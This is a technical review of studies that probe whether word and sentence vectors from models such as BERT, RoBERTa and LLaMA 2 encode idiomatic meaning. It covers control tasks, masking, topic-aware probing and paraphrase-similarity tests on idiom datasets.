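The average of a sentence's word vectors reflects how many words the sentence has. Coordinates that differ from word to word partly cancel, so the average of many vectors tends to have a smaller magnitude than the average of a few. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, trained classifiers to sort sentences into six length bands. The AUC was 0.87 with averaged GloVe vectors, 0.96 with BERT and 0.98 with RoBERTa.

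If the idiomatic sentences in a collection were longer than the literal ones, a classifier could use length to tell them apart, and testing it on expressions absent from the training data would not reveal this. Most standard probing tasks avoid the problem by using sentences of similar length, but idiom collections consist of sentences from ordinary text that are not matched for length.

Sentence length is probably not the main explanation, though. Tan and Jiang's classifier used only the vectors of the expression itself and was still about 90% accurate. In Fakharian and Cook's preliminary experiments with fine-tuned models, a vector built from the verb and the noun did about as well as one for the whole sentence. BERT's layers could still pass some information about sentence length into the expression's vectors, so a test on length-matched sentences would be useful.

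### Control tasks

The neural network that Nedumpozhimana and colleagues trained on BERT's vectors has 768 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and about 77,000 adjustable weights, and they trained it on 929 sentences. A linear classifier on the same vectors has 769 weights. A network with so many weights might learn to separate literal from idiomatic uses by combining weak cues in the vectors, even if the vectors don't encode the distinction directly.

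Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In part-of-speech labelling, the correct labels for "the dog chased the cat" are determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "the" is assigned verb, "dog" adverb, "chased" noun and "cat" verb, the labels for the sentence become verb, adverb, noun, verb, verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a classifier has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its label.

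Formally, C(v) is a label drawn independently at random for each word v, and the control labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A classifier with high accuracy and low selectivity is good at memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang trained several classifiers on the lower contextual layer of ELMo:

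| Classifier | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers do equally well on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to constrain such classifiers, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

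Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's lower contextual layer than on the upper one (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the upper layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word a vector belongs to in the lower layer, and that classifiers use this.

A control task for idioms would label each expression by coin toss, so that, say, every sentence with "blow whistle" counts as idiomatic and every sentence with "see star" as literal. If a classifier scored 90% on the real labels and 88% on the coin-toss labels, the 90% would be little evidence that the model represents idiomaticity. On an unseen-expression split, accuracy on the coin-toss labels has to be about 50%, because the training data contains no information about the coin toss for a new expression. The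 split therefore already serves most of the purpose of a control task. Hewitt and Liang similarly point out that a classifier can beat chance on a control task for words only on words that occurred in its training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels in control tasks make the task trivial and nothing like natural language. A lookup with no learned weights can solve it by returning the label each word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

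Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that accuracy on the control task depends partly on the vectors, so it does not measure the classifier alone. A linear classifier scored 49% on the control task with vectors from GPT-2 and 36% with vectors from a copy of GPT-2 whose weights had been reset at random.

The randomised copy is a useful baseline because it contains nothing learned from text. A neural classifier trained on its vectors labelled 48% of the parts of speech correctly, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common label. Even an untrained network gives each word a fairly recognisable vector, and a classifier can learn a lot from that. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability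 research, presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

For idioms, the most informative check compares simple and powerful classifiers on the same vectors. With Skip-Thought vectors, replacing the linear classifier with the neural network raised micro F1 by only 0.01, on both seen and unseen expressions. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, responding to Hewitt and Liang's warning, later gave the neural network a random vector for each sentence in place of BERT's. It scored an AUC of 0.5, so it could not learn the task from noise. This is a weak check because a fresh random vector for each sentence does not reveal which expression the sentence contains. Averaging random but fixed word vectors would give the classifier a chance to memorise expressions and would be a harder test of the original claim.

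### Ranking the training expressions

If a classifier learns something general, some expressions should be better training material than others, and their properties might reveal what it learns. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues used the Shapley value, a game-theoretic way to divide a team's success among its players, to measure how useful each expression is for training. Here the players are the training expressions, and the success v(S) of a set of expressions S is the AUC of a classifier trained on S. An expression's Shapley value is the gain in v from adding it to the training set, averaged over all the orders in which the expressions could be added.

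Suppose there are only two expressions, A and B. In this invented example, the AUC is 0.50 with no training data, 0.80 with A, 0.60 with B and 0.85 with both. Adding A first raises the AUC by 0.30, and adding it second raises it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. B adds 0.10 if it is first and 0.05 if it is second, so its value is 0.075. The two values sum to 0.35, the total improvement over having no data.

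With 26 expressions there are more than 67 million possible training sets, so the researchers had to sample. For each expression they drew ten sets that contained it, trained one classifier on each set and another on the same set without the expression, and averaged the differences. This took 520 classifiers. Ten differences per expression is not many, but a second ranking agreed closely with the first. They trained a separate classifier on each expression alone and tested it on all 26, and these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Shapley values. A few expressions from the two experiments:

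| Training expression | Sentences | Share idiomatic | Shapley value | AUC on the same expression | AUC on the other 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blow whistle | 78 | 35% | 0.053 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| pull plug | 64 | 69% | 0.047 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| hold fire | 23 | 30% | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| lose head | 40 | 53% | 0.021 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| see star | 61 | 8% | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

In the "hold fire" row, a classifier trained on fewer than two dozen sentences containing that one expression ranked idiomatic above literal uses of 25 other expressions 83% of the time. It can't have memorised anything about those expressions, so this is some of the best evidence that idiomatic uses of different expressions have something in common in BERT's vectors.

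An expression's usefulness also depends on how much it helps a classifier recognise other expressions. The Shapley values had a correlation of 0.86 with the AUC on the other 25 expressions, but only 0.23 with the AUC on the expression itself. For example, a classifier trained on "see star" handles that expression almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on the others, perhaps because only five of the "see star" sentences are idiomatic.

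To find out what makes an expression useful, the researchers compared the Shapley values with several properties, including fixedness, which combines two measures from Fazly, Cook and Stevenson. Lexical fixedness is high when the verb and noun occur together much more often than would be expected from their separate frequencies. Syntactic fixedness is high when the pair's grammatical patterns differ from those of a typical verb and noun. "Spill the beans" is lexically fixed, since "spill the peas" has no idiomatic sense, but "blow one's trumpet" is less so, since it has the variant "toot one's horn".

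The researchers measured two other properties with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by which words tend to occur together. Topic coverage is how closely the topics of an expression's sentences match those of the whole collection. Topic divergence is how far the topics of its idiomatic sentences differ from those of its literal ones.

| Property of the expression | Correlation with Shapley value |
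|---|---|
| Topic coverage | 0.34 |
| Fixedness | 0.20 |
| Number of sentences | 0.17 |
| Share of idiomatic sentences | 0.02 |
| Topic divergence | −0.10 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that fixedness and topic both contribute and that neither dominates. The correlations support little more than that, because with 26 expressions a correlation must reach about 0.39 to differ reliably from zero, and none of these does.

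Expressions whose idiomatic and literal uses differ sharply in topic were no more useful as training material than others. This surprised the researchers, because such expressions should be the best training material if the classifier works by learning that some topics go with idiomatic use.

They also chose training expressions by each property and tested on unseen ones. Choosing by Shapley value worked best, reaching an AUC of 0.87 with only seven expressions. However, the Shapley values came from tests on all 26 expressions, including those now treated as unseen, so the selection used some information about the test expressions. The advantage was also modest, at about 3.5% over random choice across all training set sizes, compared with 2.9% for choosing by fixedness.

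### Hiding the expression

The properties of training expressions reveal little about which part of a sentence a classifier relies on. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021), in *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*, looked for that part directly. The title refers to Cacciari and Tabossi's 1988 proposal that a person recognises an idiom only after processing a particular part of it, the idiomatic key. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher use the term more broadly, for whatever part of a sentence signals to BERT that an expression is idiomatic.

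They started from the 550 literal and 2,016 idiomatic sentences in VNC-Tokens. To balance the labels, they combined all the literal sentences with 550 randomly chosen idiomatic ones, and repeated the draw to get 20 samples of 1,100 sentences. In each sample, they trained a neural classifier on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The classifier took the average of BERT's frozen final-layer vectors as input and produced a score between 0 (literal) and 1 (idiomatic).

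They then hid parts of the test sentences without changing the classifier. In word masking, they replaced two words with BERT's marker for a hidden word before BERT processed the sentence. In embedding masking, BERT processed the whole sentence, and they left two of the resulting word vectors out of the average. The two words were either the verb and noun of the expression or random words from elsewhere in the sentence.

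| What the researchers hid | Mean score, idiomatic sentences | Mean score, literal sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| The expression, before BERT | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Two random words, before BERT | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| The expression's vectors, after BERT | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Two random vectors, after BERT | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Hiding the expression had a larger effect than hiding random words, and the difference was statistically significant for both idiomatic and literal sentences. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that the information BERT uses to recognise an idiom is mainly in the expression itself and partly in the context.

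The size of the drop doesn't fit that conclusion well. The average scores for idiomatic and literal sentences are 0.68 apart with nothing hidden and 0.55 apart with the expression hidden, so about four fifths of the separation remains. The experiment supports a claim about individual words, that two words of the expression matter more than two words from elsewhere. To show that most of the signal is in the expression, the researchers would need to hide everything else and find that the classifier still worked.

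The comparison with random words is also uneven, because the verb and the noun are both content words, while a random pair will often include words like "the" or "of". Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher recognise this and suggest masking different categories of words in future work.

The four fifths that survives may not all come from the topic of the sentence. Small words such as articles and possessives stay in place, so some grammatical evidence remains, such as whether "stars" had "the" in front of it. BERT was also trained to predict hidden words, so it may partly restore a familiar expression from the words that remain. The classifier may also detect the expression from traces in the neighbouring vectors.

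This last possibility matters because the researchers split the data by sentence, so the same expressions occur in training and test. They balanced the total numbers of idiomatic and literal sentences, but not the numbers for each expression. On average, a sample keeps about 27% of the idiomatic sentences and all of the literal ones, which for "see star" means one or two idiomatic sentences against 56 literal ones. A classifier could label almost all of these correctly by recognizing the expression and always choosing "literal". Repeating the experiment with test expressions that do not appear in training would show how much of the remaining gap depends on recognizing expressions.

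### Testing on a new topic

Since classifiers keep so much of their performance without the expression, they may well be relying on the topic of the sentence. In 2024 Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher introduced topic-aware probing to measure how much topic contributes. They train a classifier on sentences about one topic, then test it on other sentences about that topic and on sentences about different topics. A large drop in performance on the different topics means that the classifier depends on topic.

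A topic model first divides the 2,566 labelled sentences of VNC-Tokens into topics. The researchers merge topics with too few sentences of either label, then split each topic into five parts. For each part in turn, they train a classifier on the topic's other four parts and test it on the held-out part and on the corresponding part of every other topic. Because the right number of topics is unclear, they repeat the procedure with ten topic models, allowing from 5 to 50 topics, and average the results.

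To check the method, they applied it to a task where topic should be irrelevant, which is detecting whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words. BERT's best layer scored 0.94 on both familiar and new topics, as the researchers had hoped. On idioms the picture was different:

| Vectors | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.008 |
| GloVe, averaged | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.118 |
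| BERT, initial layer | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.098 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.090 |
| BERT, final layer | 0.841 | 0.729 | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa, best layer | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.105 |

Every set of trained vectors does worse on new topics, by 9 to 13 points counting all the layers. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT, but its score drops more on new topics at every layer. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat GloVe as a nearly pure measure of topic because it is built from counts of which words occur together. Since GloVe gets most of the way to BERT's score, they conclude that these models distinguish idiomatic usage mainly by topic, with some help from other information in the middle layers.

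BERT's best layer scores 0.36 above chance on familiar topics and 0.27 above chance on new ones, so it keeps about three quarters of its advantage over guessing when the topic changes. Its lead over GloVe is also larger on new topics (0.11) than on familiar ones (0.09). BERT's advantage over averaged static vectors therefore probably doesn't come mainly from encoding topic better.

GloVe is also a poor stand-in for topic. Averaged GloVe vectors predict whether a sentence is in the past or present tense with an AUC of 0.93, and tense is not a topic. The argument that GloVe encodes little besides topic rests on the word-swapping task in the same paper, where it does no better than random vectors. Swapping two words can't change the average of a set of static vectors, so GloVe would fail this task whatever else it encoded. For idioms, the average includes the vectors of the expression's own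 words, so a classifier can use it to memorise expressions and word forms. This presumably accounts for some of GloVe's 0.775.

Topic and expression are tangled in the data as well. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher measured how widely the sentences of each expression spread across topics, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log n

p_i is the share of the sentences that fall in topic i, and n is the number of topics. H is 1 if the sentences are spread evenly and 0 if they all belong to one topic. If they are split equally between two of three topics, H is 0.63. The average for individual expressions was 0.39, compared with 0.85 for all idiomatic sentences and 0.81 for all literal ones. Most expressions are therefore concentrated in a few topics, so a classifier tested on a new topic is usually tested on new expressions too. The study acknowledges this overlap and can't determine how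 much of the drop is due to new topics and how much to new expressions.

An experiment that varied topic and expression independently would need more data. With 50 topics, an average topic has about 50 sentences before any merging, which is very little to train a network on. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher propose extending the work to larger collections such as MAGPIE and to models like GPT and Llama. Their results cover only English and two BERT-type models, so they don't show whether later generative models depend on topic as much.

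### Is topic a confound or a legitimate cue?

People also use topic to tell literal from idiomatic uses, so it would be odd to fault a classifier for doing the same. Someone who reads that the referee blew the whistle after ninety minutes knows from the football context that the whistle is a real one. *MICE* chose expressions on the assumption that speakers can use context to tell the senses apart, and its two annotators agreed well (0.952) over the whole collection. People struggle when the context is less helpful. For a Slovene expression that literally means "as if cut off" and idiomatically "instantly", one annotator could not decide in 51% of a set of sentences and the other in 9%.

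Whether topic counts as a confound depends on the claim. A translation system that only has to know when not to translate word for word can use topic as a cue if it works. Showing that BERT represents idiomaticity requires more evidence, because BERT's vectors would encode a sentence's topic even if the model treated every expression literally, and a classifier could do well by learning that certain topics usually go with one label.

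A reader checks whether the literal meaning of an expression fits the topic. Football makes a literal reading of "blow the whistle" more likely, but not a literal reading of "spill the beans". Some early idiom detectors similarly looked for expressions that were out of place among the surrounding words. Detecting this mismatch requires information about both the expression and its context, so a classifier that relied on it could more reasonably be said to detect idiomaticity. It would also generalise to new topics and expressions, because the mismatch is the same kind of relation whatever the words are. If BERT's vectors encode some of this mismatch, we would expect the transfer from "hold fire" to 25 other expressions, though a shared difference in style or subject matter could also produce it.

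The best test cases are sentences whose topic suggests the wrong sense of the expression. In one VNC-Tokens sentence, the whistle "has finally been blown" on a dispute over a five-a-side football complex in Middlesbrough. The topic is football but the use is idiomatic, so a classifier that relied on topic alone would wrongly label it literal. A reader can tell that it is idiomatic because the whistle was blown on a dispute. A test set of such sentences, with literal counterparts, would show whether a classifier is picking up topic or sense much better than random samples from a corpus can.

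Existing collections probably make topic look more useful than it is in ordinary text. Researchers usually discard the sentences that annotators could not label, about 400 in VNC-Tokens, and *MICE* kept only those on which both annotators agreed. This leaves the sentences whose context makes clear whether the expression is idiomatic or literal.

A classifier could detect a mismatch between a phrase and its context without representing the idiom's meaning. *SemEval-2022 Task 2* tested meaning in a separate subtask on representing sentences that contain idioms. In that subtask, a model should represent "big fish" as similar to "important person" in an idiomatic context and to "large fish" in a literal one.

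## Is an idiom's vector close to the vector of its paraphrase?

If a model's vectors capture what "wet blanket" means, a good paraphrase should have nearly the same vector. The best-known test of this is *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia and colleagues, April 2021), which covered ELMo, three BERT models and, for comparison, the static GloVe vectors. For most idiomatic compounds, the paraphrase's vector was not close to the compound's, and a phrase made of similar words often came closer than a phrase with the same meaning.

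The design borrows from priming experiments in psychology, in which people process a word more easily after a related one. Garcia and colleagues assume that related expressions in a model will similarly have vectors with higher cosine similarity. They therefore predict how much each substitution in their minimal pairs should change the vector.

### The Noun Compound Senses data

The test set has 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, which human raters scored for compositionality. He et al., who later reused the compounds, count 103 idiomatic, 88 partly literal and 89 literal ones in English, with average scores of 0.95, 2.34 and 4.13 respectively. The Portuguese set has 60 of each.

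Every compound appears in three naturalistic sentences from corpora, all using it in the same sense, and in one neutral sentence that gives no hint of its meaning. For example, "This is a fish story" could describe a tale about fish or a big lie. Comparing the two kinds of sentence shows how much an informative context changes the vectors.

Garcia and colleagues then made four variants of each sentence. The first replaces the whole compound with a synonym, usually the one annotators had suggested most often, such as "brain" for "grey matter". The second replaces each word with its own synonym, which turns "grey matter" into "silvery material". These word synonyms came from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and from dictionaries, and the researchers used the most common meaning of any ambiguous word. The last two variants keep only one word of the compound, "grey" or "matter".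 Native or near-native speakers with training in linguistics checked the sentences and corrected the grammar, for instance where a new noun needed a different article. Including the originals, there are about 20 sentences per compound and 9,220 in all, 5,620 of them English.

Many of the word-by-word substitutes are intentionally strange. "Ghost town" becomes "spectre city", "close call" becomes "near claim", and "panda car", a British term for a police car, becomes "bear automobile". The substitutes are useful as a test because people notice at once that "bear automobile" doesn't mean a police car, and a model that represents the compound's meaning should distinguish the two phrases too.

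### Four probes

Let v(C | S) be the average of the vectors of compound C's word pieces when the model processes sentence S. Let v(C) be the compound's vector when the model processes it alone, and let S′ be S after a substitution.

The synonym probe compares the compound with a paraphrase of the whole:

sim = cos( v(C | S), v(synonym | S′) )

This should be close to 1 for every compound, idiomatic or literal, so its correlation with the human scores should be about 0.

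The single-word probe compares the compound with one of its own words:

sim = max over i of cos( v(C | S), v(wᵢ | S′) )

w₁ and w₂ are the compound's two words, and the probe keeps whichever gives the higher similarity, because either word may carry most of the meaning. "Wine" can reasonably replace "white wine", but neither "grey" nor "matter" can replace "grey matter". Literal compounds should therefore score higher than idiomatic ones, so the correlation should be positive.

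The word-by-word probe compares the compound with a phrase built from synonyms of its parts:

sim = cos( v(C | S), v(synonym of w₁ + synonym of w₂ | S′) )

"Marriage date" keeps most of the meaning of "wedding day", while "restless rodent" keeps none of the meaning of "eager beaver". This correlation should also be clearly positive.

The context probe compares the compound inside a sentence with the same compound on its own:

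sim = cos( v(C | S), v(C) )

Naturalistic sentences are more informative than neutral ones, so they should change the vector more, and the similarity should be lower.

The researchers also ran every probe except the context probe on whole-sentence vectors. For each compound, they averaged the similarities over the three naturalistic sentences, then computed the Spearman correlation between these averages and the human scores.

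The three BERT models were multilingual, so each used the same network for English and Portuguese. They were BERT itself; DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate it; and Sentence-BERT, a version trained further so that the cosine between two sentence vectors reflects how similar the sentences are in meaning. Sentence-BERT might be expected to do best here because it was built to measure similarity of meaning. None of the models had any training on idioms.

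### Correlations with the human scores

The whole-sentence similarities looked excellent at first. Sentences with a compound and sentences with its synonym had cosines close to 1 in naturalistic contexts. But so did sentences with the wrong substitutes, and English naturalistic sentences average 23 words, of which only one or two change. The vectors of the compounds themselves are more informative. These are the correlations for them in English naturalistic sentences:

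| Model | Synonym probe (prediction: about 0) | Single-word probe (prediction: positive) | Word-by-word probe (prediction: clearly positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| ELMo | 0.60 | 0.15 | not significant |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The results are almost the opposite of the predictions. Similarity to the synonym should not depend on idiomaticity, yet BERT's correlation between the two is 0.67, the highest in the table. Similarity to the word-by-word substitute should depend heavily on idiomaticity, but in BERT it hardly does, with a correlation of 0.21. The squared Spearman correlation, which is the share of variation two rankings have in common, is about 45% for the synonym probe and 4% for the word-by-word probe.

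The word-by-word failure is the more informative of the two. With 280 compounds, a correlation of about 0.12 is already statistically significant, so ELMo's missing correlation is close to zero. In Portuguese, none of the five models had a significant correlation on this probe, in either naturalistic or neutral sentences, while their correlations on the synonym probe ranged from 0.35 to 0.47. The pattern holds in both languages, though it is weaker in Portuguese.

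Sentence-BERT has the lowest correlation on the synonym probe, where lower is better, but it does no better than BERT on the word-by-word probe. GloVe does about as well as the contextual models, and better than all of them on the single-word probe. That is a poor result for ELMo and BERT, because GloVe's vector for "wet blanket" is just the average of its fixed vectors for "wet" and "blanket".

GloVe's scores also help to explain the pattern. A model that compared phrases only by the similarity of their words would score fairly high on the word-by-word probe for every compound, because each word is paired with its own synonym, and its score wouldn't vary much with idiomaticity. On the synonym probe, it would do well on literal compounds, whose paraphrases usually consist of related words ("music reporter" for "music journalist"), and badly on idiomatic ones, whose paraphrases usually don't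 ("brain" for "grey matter"). GloVe's scores fit this description, and BERT's are much the same. Garcia and colleagues conclude that all these models prioritize overlap in words over overlap in meaning.

### "Wet blanket"

One of the naturalistic sentences reads: "No wonder Tom couldn't work with him; he is a wet blanket." Garcia and colleagues work through this compound and four others. Their paraphrases, their word-by-word substitutes and the similarity of each to the original compound are as follows:

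| Compound | Paraphrase | Word-by-word substitute | BERT, paraphrase | BERT, word-by-word | GloVe, paraphrase | GloVe, word-by-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| field work | research | area activity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| ghost town | abandoned town | spectre city | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| close call | scary situation | near claim | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| eager beaver | hard worker | restless rodent | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
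| wet blanket | loser | damp cloak | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

As expected, GloVe's vector for "wet blanket" is closer to "damp cloak" (0.69) than to "loser" (0.21), because "damp" is close to "wet" and "cloak" is fairly close to "blanket", while "loser" has little to do with either. BERT also processes the rest of the sentence, in which Tom couldn't work with this person, so the phrase can't refer to a cloak. Even so, BERT's vector for "wet blanket" is closer to "damp cloak" (0.91) than to "loser" (0.77), and closer still to "blanket" alone (0.94).

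The gap between the two substitutes is much smaller in BERT than in GloVe (0.14 against 0.48), but anisotropy compresses the differences between BERT's cosines, so the smaller gap is not evidence of partial success. The order of the substitutes is easier to interpret, and BERT and GloVe agree in all five rows on which one is closer to the compound.

"Wet blanket" is also the most extreme of the five compounds. BERT's two numbers differ by 0.05 or less for "close call" and "eager beaver", and Garcia and colleagues call the results for the other four comparable. "Loser" isn't an ideal paraphrase for someone who spoils other people's fun, which may account for some of the gap. The "wet blanket" example shows what kind of error the models make, but the evidence that the error is general comes from the correlations over 280 compounds.

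The single-word similarities need care for a different reason. The average of two vectors always lies between them, so it can't be far from both. Even if "wet" and "blanket" were at right angles, with nothing in common, their average would have a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them. GloVe's similarity of 0.84 between "wet blanket" and "wet" therefore doesn't show that the idiom has been reduced to one of its words. High single-word similarities come largely from the averaging, so the correlation with human scores is a better guide than the raw values. Among the published examples, "poison pill" (human score 0.96) has an average similarity of 0.94 with "pill" in BERT. In Portuguese, "elefantes brancos" ("white elephants") has a score of 0.16 for idiomaticity and a similarity of 0.96 with "elefantes", while the mostly literal "mar aberto" ("open sea") has a similarity of only 0.90 with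 "aberto".

### Shared words

Garcia and colleagues looked at the 50 compounds in each language whose vectors were most similar to those of their synonyms. In English, 47 of the 50 shared a word or a piece of a word with the synonym, and in Portuguese 49 did. Some of these compounds were literal, like "music journalist" (paired with "music reporter"), and others were idiomatic, like "ghost town" (paired with "abandoned town"). So when an idiomatic compound's vector is close to its paraphrase's, it is usually because the two share a word.

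A few of the published Portuguese examples suggest that the lack of a shared word matters even when the compound is literal. "Agente secreto" ("secret agent") has a human score of 4.58, toward the literal end of the scale, and its BERT similarity to "espião" ("spy"), a very close synonym, is 0.81. "Sexto sentido" ("sixth sense") has a score of 1.4, toward the idiomatic end, but its similarity to "intuição" ("intuition") is almost the same, at 0.79.

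Part of the 0.67 on the synonym probe may reflect how people paraphrase. Annotators paraphrasing a literal compound tend to keep one of its words or use a closely related one, which they can't do for an idiom. He et al. checked this by removing every compound that shared a word with its synonym, and idiomatic compounds still did worse than literal ones on their related measures. Repeated words therefore don't fully explain the difference, though similar words still could.

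The word-by-word probe doesn't have this problem, because its substitutes never depend on what annotators suggested for the whole. "Dirty money", "dinner jacket" and "radioactive waste" have human scores of 2.21, 3.04 and 4.58, so BERT should give the lowest similarity to the substitute for "dirty money" and the highest to the one for "radioactive waste", but it does the reverse. "Dinner jacket" and "appetizer costume" have a similarity of 0.92, while "radioactive waste" and "dangerous rubbish", a passable description, have 0.84. The Portuguese "gatos-pingados" (literally "dripping cats") means a handful of people and has a human score of 0, yet its similarity to "felinos chuviscados" ("drizzled felines") is 0.92 in BERT.

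The human scores are also open to question. One English sentence says that a three-month limit "is not a brick wall", and the annotators' synonym for the compound is "obstacle", which is the figurative sense. But "brick wall" has a score of 3.79, well towards the literal end. BERT gives "obstacle" a similarity of only 0.64. In a case like this, the low similarity is an error, but it lowers the correlation on the synonym probe and makes the model look better than it is.

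Garcia and colleagues also tried other ways of making a vector for the compound. Joining the word vectors end to end helped slightly. Learning a single vector for each compound helped more, with correlations of 0.30 on the synonym probe and 0.39 on the word-by-word probe.

### In and out of context

For the BERT models, the similarity between a compound's vector in an informative sentence and its vector in isolation was generally above 0.8. The two should differ noticeably if BERT used the sentence to work out what the compound means. In naturalistic sentences, the compound's vector was about as close to its vector in isolation as to the vector of its synonym in the same sentence. In neutral sentences, it was closer to its vector in isolation. How much the vector changed between isolation and a sentence had little to do with how idiomatic the compound was. In English, multilingual BERT's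 similarities had no significant correlation with human idiomaticity scores, and those of DistilBERT and Sentence-BERT had weak correlations in opposite directions.

Individual compounds show how irregular the effect of context is in BERT:

| Compound | Human score | In context vs alone, naturalistic | In context vs alone, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| engine room | 4.93 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| rice paper | 4.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
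| bad apple | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| bad hat | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| melting pot | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Neutral sentences change the vectors less, as predicted. But the compounds with the largest and smallest differences between the two columns, "engine room" and "rice paper", are both literal. Garcia and colleagues expected a large difference for "bad apple", which can mean a rotten fruit or a troublemaker and means a troublemaker in the naturalistic sentences, but the difference was only 0.06.

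This is the weakest of the four tests. "Eager beaver" means the same thing on its own as it does in a sentence, so even a model that understood it perfectly would produce a high similarity. The result for "bad apple" is also hard to interpret. Its idiomatic sense is common and might be the one BERT's vector reflects without context, so a model that had learned that sense as the default would give similar numbers to a model that ignores context. We should also expect a compound to resemble itself more than it resembles a synonym with different words, since two occurrences of "bad apple" start from identical vectors.

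The results on the other three probes were very similar in neutral and naturalistic sentences. In Sentence-BERT, for example, the compounds' similarities in the two kinds of sentence correlated at above 0.85 in English and 0.76 in Portuguese. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't use context in a way that captures idiomaticity, since a neutral sentence such as "This is an eager beaver" gives much the same results as one about Eric leaving work late. But the three naturalistic sentences for each compound all illustrate one sense, so if the compound has only that sense, a person's judgements would also be nearly the same in both conditions.

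In these tests, a sentence that makes a compound's idiomatic meaning obvious does not move its vector usefully closer to that of its paraphrase. "Wet blanket" has a similarity of 0.79 with "loser" in the neutral sentence, and 0.77 when the sentence says that Tom couldn't work with him. Context does change BERT's vectors, and Tan and Jiang's classifier gained about ten points of accuracy from it, but the changes seem to be in directions that have little effect on this similarity.

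### Larger models and search engines

The models in the 2021 study are small by present standards. In 2024, He and colleagues reran the probes with LLaMA 2, which did much better on some compounds. It puts "grey matter" closer to "brain" (0.81) than to "silvery material" (0.69), whereas multilingual BERT puts it closer to "silvery material" (0.88) than to "brain" (0.78). But over all the English compounds in naturalistic sentences, LLaMA 2's correlations were 0.36 on the synonym probe and 0.29 on the word-by-word probe. The gap is smaller than BERT's, but the word-by-word correlation should be the higher of the two.

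The most recent test comes from information retrieval. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 24 embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a vector so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. The models have between 100 million and 9 billion parameters, and many derive from large generative models such as Qwen and Mistral.

The data cover 107 potentially idiomatic expressions from MAGPIE, each with 100 short documents. Forty use the expression literally, 20 use it idiomatically, 20 are copies of the idiomatic texts with a plain explanation in place of the idiom, and 20 are separate texts that express the same idea without the idiom. Google's Gemini models wrote the texts on ten subjects, from sport to medicine, and human annotators checked or corrected part of them. Each query is a new sentence containing the expression. If the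 query is idiomatic, the search should return the 60 documents that express the idiomatic meaning, with or without the idiom. If it is literal, the search should return the 40 literal documents. The score is the share of correct documents among the top 60 or the top 40, respectively.

The models scored about 21% on average when they turned each query into a single vector without further help. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on topic and surface similarity. For example, a query about a politician who breaks the ice at a summit resembles other texts about politics, whether or not they involve breaking the ice. Using only the vectors of the expression's words, still computed in the context of the sentence, raised the average to about 33% and improved 22 of the 24 models. Adding an instruction that pointed to the expression and asked for texts with the same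 meaning raised it to about 43%. The best single score was 59%, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but model size was a poor predictor of scores overall.

A simple search for the words of the expression would average 50% across the two kinds of query, and only six of the 24 models score higher, even with both the instruction and the expression's own vectors. The search would find the 20 idiomatic and 40 literal documents that contain the expression, but none of the paraphrases. For an idiomatic query, 20 of those 60 are correct, or 33%. For a literal query, a random 40 of the 60 would be about 67% correct. A model could therefore get most of the way to the best published scores without connecting an idiom to its meaning.

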